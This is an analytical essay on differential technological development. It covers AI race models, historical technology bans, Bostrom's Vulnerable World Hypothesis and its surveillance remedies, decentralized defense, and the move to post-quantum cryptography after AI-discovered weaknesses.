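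Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three AI labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so neither figure is a forecast. The comparison also assumes that safety research keeps producing useful knowledge over time. If it produced none, and the main danger came from models already in use, going slower would add risk.

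In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than labs that slow down together, because its rivals slow down only partly. Even labs that act together have to slow down a lot to gain much time. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to research from 50% to 25% postpones the end of the period by only about four months, because the total supply keeps doubling every six months.

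Ordinary markets have a milder version of this problem. Airlines have strong reasons to pay for safety because passengers notice crashes. A company has much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, or harm that arrives decades later, because its customers won't pay extra to prevent it. Nielsen has proposed widening the alignment problem in AI so that the task is to get a liberal society, including its markets, to give strong priority to differential technological development.

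### Bans that held and bans that failed

In Sandberg's survey of past bans, the successful ones tended to involve large, expensive and visible equipment, little demand, or a single point of decision and enforcement. Those that failed usually involved technology that was cheap to develop out of sight, strong incentives, or many parties.

A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low, though some armies have developed lasers that dazzle. There is also very little demand for human reproductive cloning. The bans on both technologies have gaps, but the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because software is easy to copy and businesses in the growing internet economy wanted it.

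Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than use. Decades of drug prohibition left production and use widespread but drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to delay an invention, at least one that needs open laboratories and legal funding. But restricting research doesn't always work. In 1996 Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but the work continued with money from private funders and several states.

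Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember only the weapons that countries built. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists dozens of technologies that governments delayed or gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Countries dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered.

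Some of these cases are weak evidence, as Maas partly admits. Officials sometimes gave up a project because it looked unworkable or too expensive, which doesn't show that they would give up something that worked. The nuclear programs are stronger evidence, because by then everyone knew the bomb worked. They are also a direct test of the Mechanize view, since Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons a truer test of control than nuclear power, which has substitutes. The result is mixed. Nobody stopped the first bomb or the arms race, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

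The Soviet bomb also gives a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay a technology. It came four years after the American one, and Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have taken another year or two without spies in the Manhattan Project. A delay that long is useful when danger is rising, although it wouldn't have prevented the Cold War.

### Speeding up protection

Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each brought a technology forward, probably by a decade or more. He considers them poor models because the United States spent a noticeable share of its national budget on both to compete with a rival superpower.

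Solar power is a better one. The price of panels has roughly halved with every three doublings of total shipments, and the early doublings are cheap to buy. Going from one gigawatt of panels to eight takes seven more gigawatts, but going from 1,000 to 8,000 takes another 7,000. Governments that subsidized panels while the industry was tiny could therefore move the price a long way for relatively little money. (Prices and shipments moving together doesn't prove that the purchases caused the whole fall, and Sandberg mentions redesign and standardization among other causes.)

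Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can easily restrict an energy source because it has substitutes. Drago answers that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and that people set out to make one. Drago's reply is stronger, because once solar panels were cheap enough, competition favored them and utilities bought them to save money.

Many protective technologies will never have enough sales to drive down their cost. A vaccine against a virus that doesn't yet exist, for example, has no regular customers, so someone has to keep paying for it out of concern about the risk.

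### Pacing AI in 2026

Advanced AI meets some of Sandberg's conditions but not others. Training the largest models requires expensive, conspicuous data centers, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. But the incentives to build it are very strong, many companies and several governments are involved, and a finished model is as easy to copy as any other software. AI companies also have products to sell at every stage of development, whereas past restraint was easier, according to Maas, when a technology took a long time to develop and gave companies nothing to sell along the way.

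In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So a leading lab will sometimes give up a release while competing with other labs. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after only a short delay, and shelving a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using what it learned to build the next model.

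Six leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord the day after news of the shelved release. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much from getting ahead. Audits could lower the risk in other ways, but probably not by enough. In Gan's model, making every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

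Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a law that addresses speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

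Sacks is right that established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to afford, and a founder of one of the leading labs is not a neutral party. But the waiting period would fall hardest on whoever has the strongest models, so a leading lab would have little reason to want it if its aim were to stay ahead. A bigger problem is that an American law wouldn't bind labs abroad. One wait of two or three months might not end the United States' lead, but the delays would add up if every new generation of models required another.

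A delay of two or three months is also short compared with the roughly four years between racing and a common rule in Gan's model. It would still be worth having, because each extra month of delay for the whole industry, starting from racing speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe in that model by about two percentage points.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for something more modest in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These could include ways for countries to check each other's compliance, which Sandberg counts as a safety technology. Slowing down together requires rivals to agree, but a single government or foundation can start funding ways to check compliance before any agreement exists.

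## Would a head start for defense be enough?

Even if funders choose the right protective technology and finish it before the danger arrives, people can still be at risk if the defense stops only some attacks or if hardly anyone installs it. Some dangers may have no adequate defense, which is why Bostrom also considered remedies much more drastic than differential technological development.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

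In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

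Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. A government could close physics departments, but some of the students who were shut out would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in the optimistic version, Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities before harsh policing brings the danger under control.

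Real bombs are hard to make, but the next invention might not be. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only exception is a civilization that has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

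- *Limited preventive policing.* States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

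Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an "open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A civilization could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once chemists there can make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. (Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations.)

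### What an early defense could do

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and an early defense would help much more with some than with others.

"Easy nukes" is a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. A more destructive technology doesn't have to be as easy to use to pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years.

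Air filters and fast vaccines work against many different germs, so having them in place early might prevent a biological vulnerability from ever arising. There may be no comparable defense against nuclear explosions. A defense that stops only some attacks reduces the risk of devastation surprisingly little. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the group would include about 8,000 people worldwide, and we can assume that each attempts one attack. Nobody knows how many successful attacks it would take to devastate civilization, so we can treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. The chance that *k* successful attacks are enough is then proportional to log *k*.

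Suppose there are 8,000 attacks and the risk is proportional to the logarithm of their number. A defense that stops half of them reduces the risk by only 8%, since log 4,000 / log 8,000 is about 0.92. Stopping 99% leaves 80 attacks and cuts the risk by about half. Bostrom similarly reasons that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%.

In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which whoever launches a nuclear attack first escapes nearly unharmed. Protection can help a lot here because it only has to change the calculations of a few governments. Many nuclear strategists credit missile submarines with making the Cold War more stable from the mid-1960s, since neither side could expect to sink the other's whole fleet in a surprise attack.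 But a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Bostrom adds that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten to undermine deterrence, so even a defense that arrived in time can later lose its effect.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, huge numbers of people each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C. He suspects that at least half the world's people would do something that saved each of them as little as 1% of annual income, even if together they ruined civilization. Moral persuasion that raised this threshold to 2% would help only when the saving is between 1% and 2%. A substitute technology can remove the saving. If coal power saves a household 5% of its income and research makes solar power just as cheap, nobody has to become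 more altruistic to give up coal. Differential technological development is well suited to this type, as long as the substitute spreads before the damage is done.

In a *Type-0* vulnerability, everyone agrees to go ahead with a technology whose hidden risk then devastates civilization by accident. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from a bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the earlier one. Nobody can build a specific defense against an unsuspected danger, but people could develop better simulations and independent checks before the technology itself. Even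 these fail if a careless team carries on after a cautious one has stopped.

### When buying time is not enough

Bostrom concedes that changing the order of inventions is not enough if a good defense is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage even at *technological maturity*. He uses this term for the point at which people have nearly reached the greatest productivity and control over nature they could ever achieve.

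Suppose a technology adds a 0.5% risk of catastrophe every month and no defense ever arrives. Over 50 years, or 600 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^600, about 95.1%. Delaying the technology by a year lowers this only to 1 − 0.995^588, about 94.8%. The same delay nearly halved the risk when a complete defense was due after 24 months. Bringing the 50-year total below 10% would require permanently cutting the monthly risk by more than 96%, to under 0.018%.

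This doesn't make the principle useless, because people rarely know in advance whether a good defense is merely late or impossible, and a year's delay gives them time to find out. Bostrom still thinks that anyone who works on or funds new technology and cares about the long-term future should try to follow the principle. But if the hypothesis is true, people will eventually face a danger that they can't avoid just by changing the order of inventions.

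### Policing and world government

Bostrom's general remedy is to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. Extremely effective preventive policing would let states stop individuals before they used an easily made weapon. Strong global governance would stop states from attacking each other or from ignoring what their own citizens were doing. A dangerous enough germ would require both, since a single country with lax policing could endanger everyone.

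To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He thinks states might have to build the system before they need it, because there could be only hours or days between a blogger explaining how to misuse a scientific result and somebody trying it. States could leave the system mostly switched off until they needed it, but he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

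Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits or say whether his remedies would be good overall. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and selling synthetic DNA only through a few closely monitored companies.

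The system could do as much harm as the disasters it is supposed to prevent. The Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years. A world government that killed the same share of its population would pass Bostrom's own threshold for devastation, the death of 15% of humanity, with no foreign army to stop it. It might also want dangerous weapons and AI systems to keep itself in power. And a government with the power to solve a problem might not use it. Many states, for example, still subsidize fossil fuels within their own borders even though they could easily stop.

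Surveillance might even create more people who want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalizes more people, whose existence then justifies more surveillance.

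A novel is thin evidence for this, although Ćirković also draws on scholars of totalitarianism. Doubling the apocalyptic residual from 8,000 to 16,000 is also less alarming than it sounds, because on the assumptions used above it raises the risk by only about 8%. For the same reason, the deradicalization programs he recommends would have to be extraordinarily successful to make much difference to Type-1 risk. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can avoid the worst ones. That could help with sorting, but a good map would also help anyone looking for an easy weapon, so its makers would have to keep parts of it secret.

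Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy but doesn't want to dismiss it by reflex. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, but has done surprisingly little harm with the information. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of people's liberties. States have usually designed surveillance to protect the regime, with little outside oversight, so there may be much better designs that nobody has tried. The research seems worth funding. But Apple can lose customers if it abuses their trust, and a world state wouldn't face that risk because its citizens couldn't leave.

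Bostrom counts institutions and procedures as technologies, so somebody must also judge whether a surveillance system is protective or dangerous. Like the missile shield, it could be either, depending on who controls it.

### Defense without central control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes to avoid the choice between catastrophe and central control. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed *d/acc*, which mainly means defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He wants faster work on technologies that make people harder to harm or dominate, such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software. He cites the historical example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people defend themselves and keep a decentralized government.

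The destructive power of a technology depends partly on its surroundings, which supports Buterin's approach. Nielsen notes that fire is much easier to deal with where people have flame-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws. But he complains that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make markets favor protective technologies. He suggests taxing harmful technologies, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" modeled on carbon taxes.

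Buterin's approach is strongest where cheap, widely available defenses can work, as they might against many germs. It offers much less against "easy nukes", and Buterin doesn't rely on it entirely. In a 2025 follow-up, he described a fallback for advanced AI, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, which would require a good deal of coordination.

Some people would rather speed up all research. If it went twice as fast, the time between a weapon and its defense would shrink by half, and so, roughly, would the risk. This works only if a defense exists and people can deploy it twice as fast too; otherwise, they just face the danger sooner.

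Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some conflicts, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. For example, an invader can find a gap in the front when both armies are small, but not once both are large enough for the defender to cover the whole front.

They apply the same idea to software. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has *N* security flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

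1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]^*N*.

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds 1% of them, the attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one that the defender missed. That chance rises to 94% when each side finds half the flaws, and falls back to about 10% when each finds 99%. AI that is good at finding flaws might therefore make software more dangerous for a while and then much safer. Helping defenders use it first could get them through the dangerous period sooner.

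This is the best reason to doubt that destruction will always keep its advantage, but it applies only when defenders can eventually cover most of the openings. Nobody can do that against "easy nukes", because every city is an opening. The calculation also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If half of all computer owners never install the repairs, an attacker who knows 99% of the flaws can break into nearly all of those owners' machines.

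### Post-quantum encryption

Sandberg calls the new encryption that cryptographers are developing against quantum computers "one clear example" of differential technological development. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most common methods of agreeing on secret keys over the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public search for replacements in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that could carry out the attack.

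But publishing a standard protects nobody until people use it. Attackers can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have the means. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple test for this. If information must stay secret for *x* years, switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, then some secrets will leak whenever

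*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose that medical records must stay secret for 10 years, a hospital needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15 years. The hospital will finish 7 years before the attack becomes possible, but it will still expose the records it sends under the old encryption in the last 3 years of the switch.

*z* began to look shorter in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Standards designed to defend against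 quantum computers thus turned out to protect against weaknesses found with AI as well.

Three days before the joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to immediately speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that delay exposes sensitive information and raises costs, according to Hale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Another official statement said the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Even so, Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve.

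Standards already existed for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to adopt those standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. That they could do so suggests that much of the delay had been a matter of priorities. But two young, rich technology companies can probably move faster than a hospital or a power company with old equipment, and attackers can concentrate on whoever switches last.

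The two companies also faced a version of Szilard's dilemma. To get people to switch quickly, they had to reveal that something was wrong, which also told attackers there was something to find. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Their warning was much more clearly worth the risk than Szilard's would be in "easy nukes", because a defense was ready and Szilard has none to offer the people he warns.

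Switching once to new cryptographic algorithms may not be enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in everyday use depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was still under way. Testing can eliminate weak candidates before they are widely used. But anyone who has installed a scheme that later fails will need to replace it quickly, and Otto considers the ability to do so a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.
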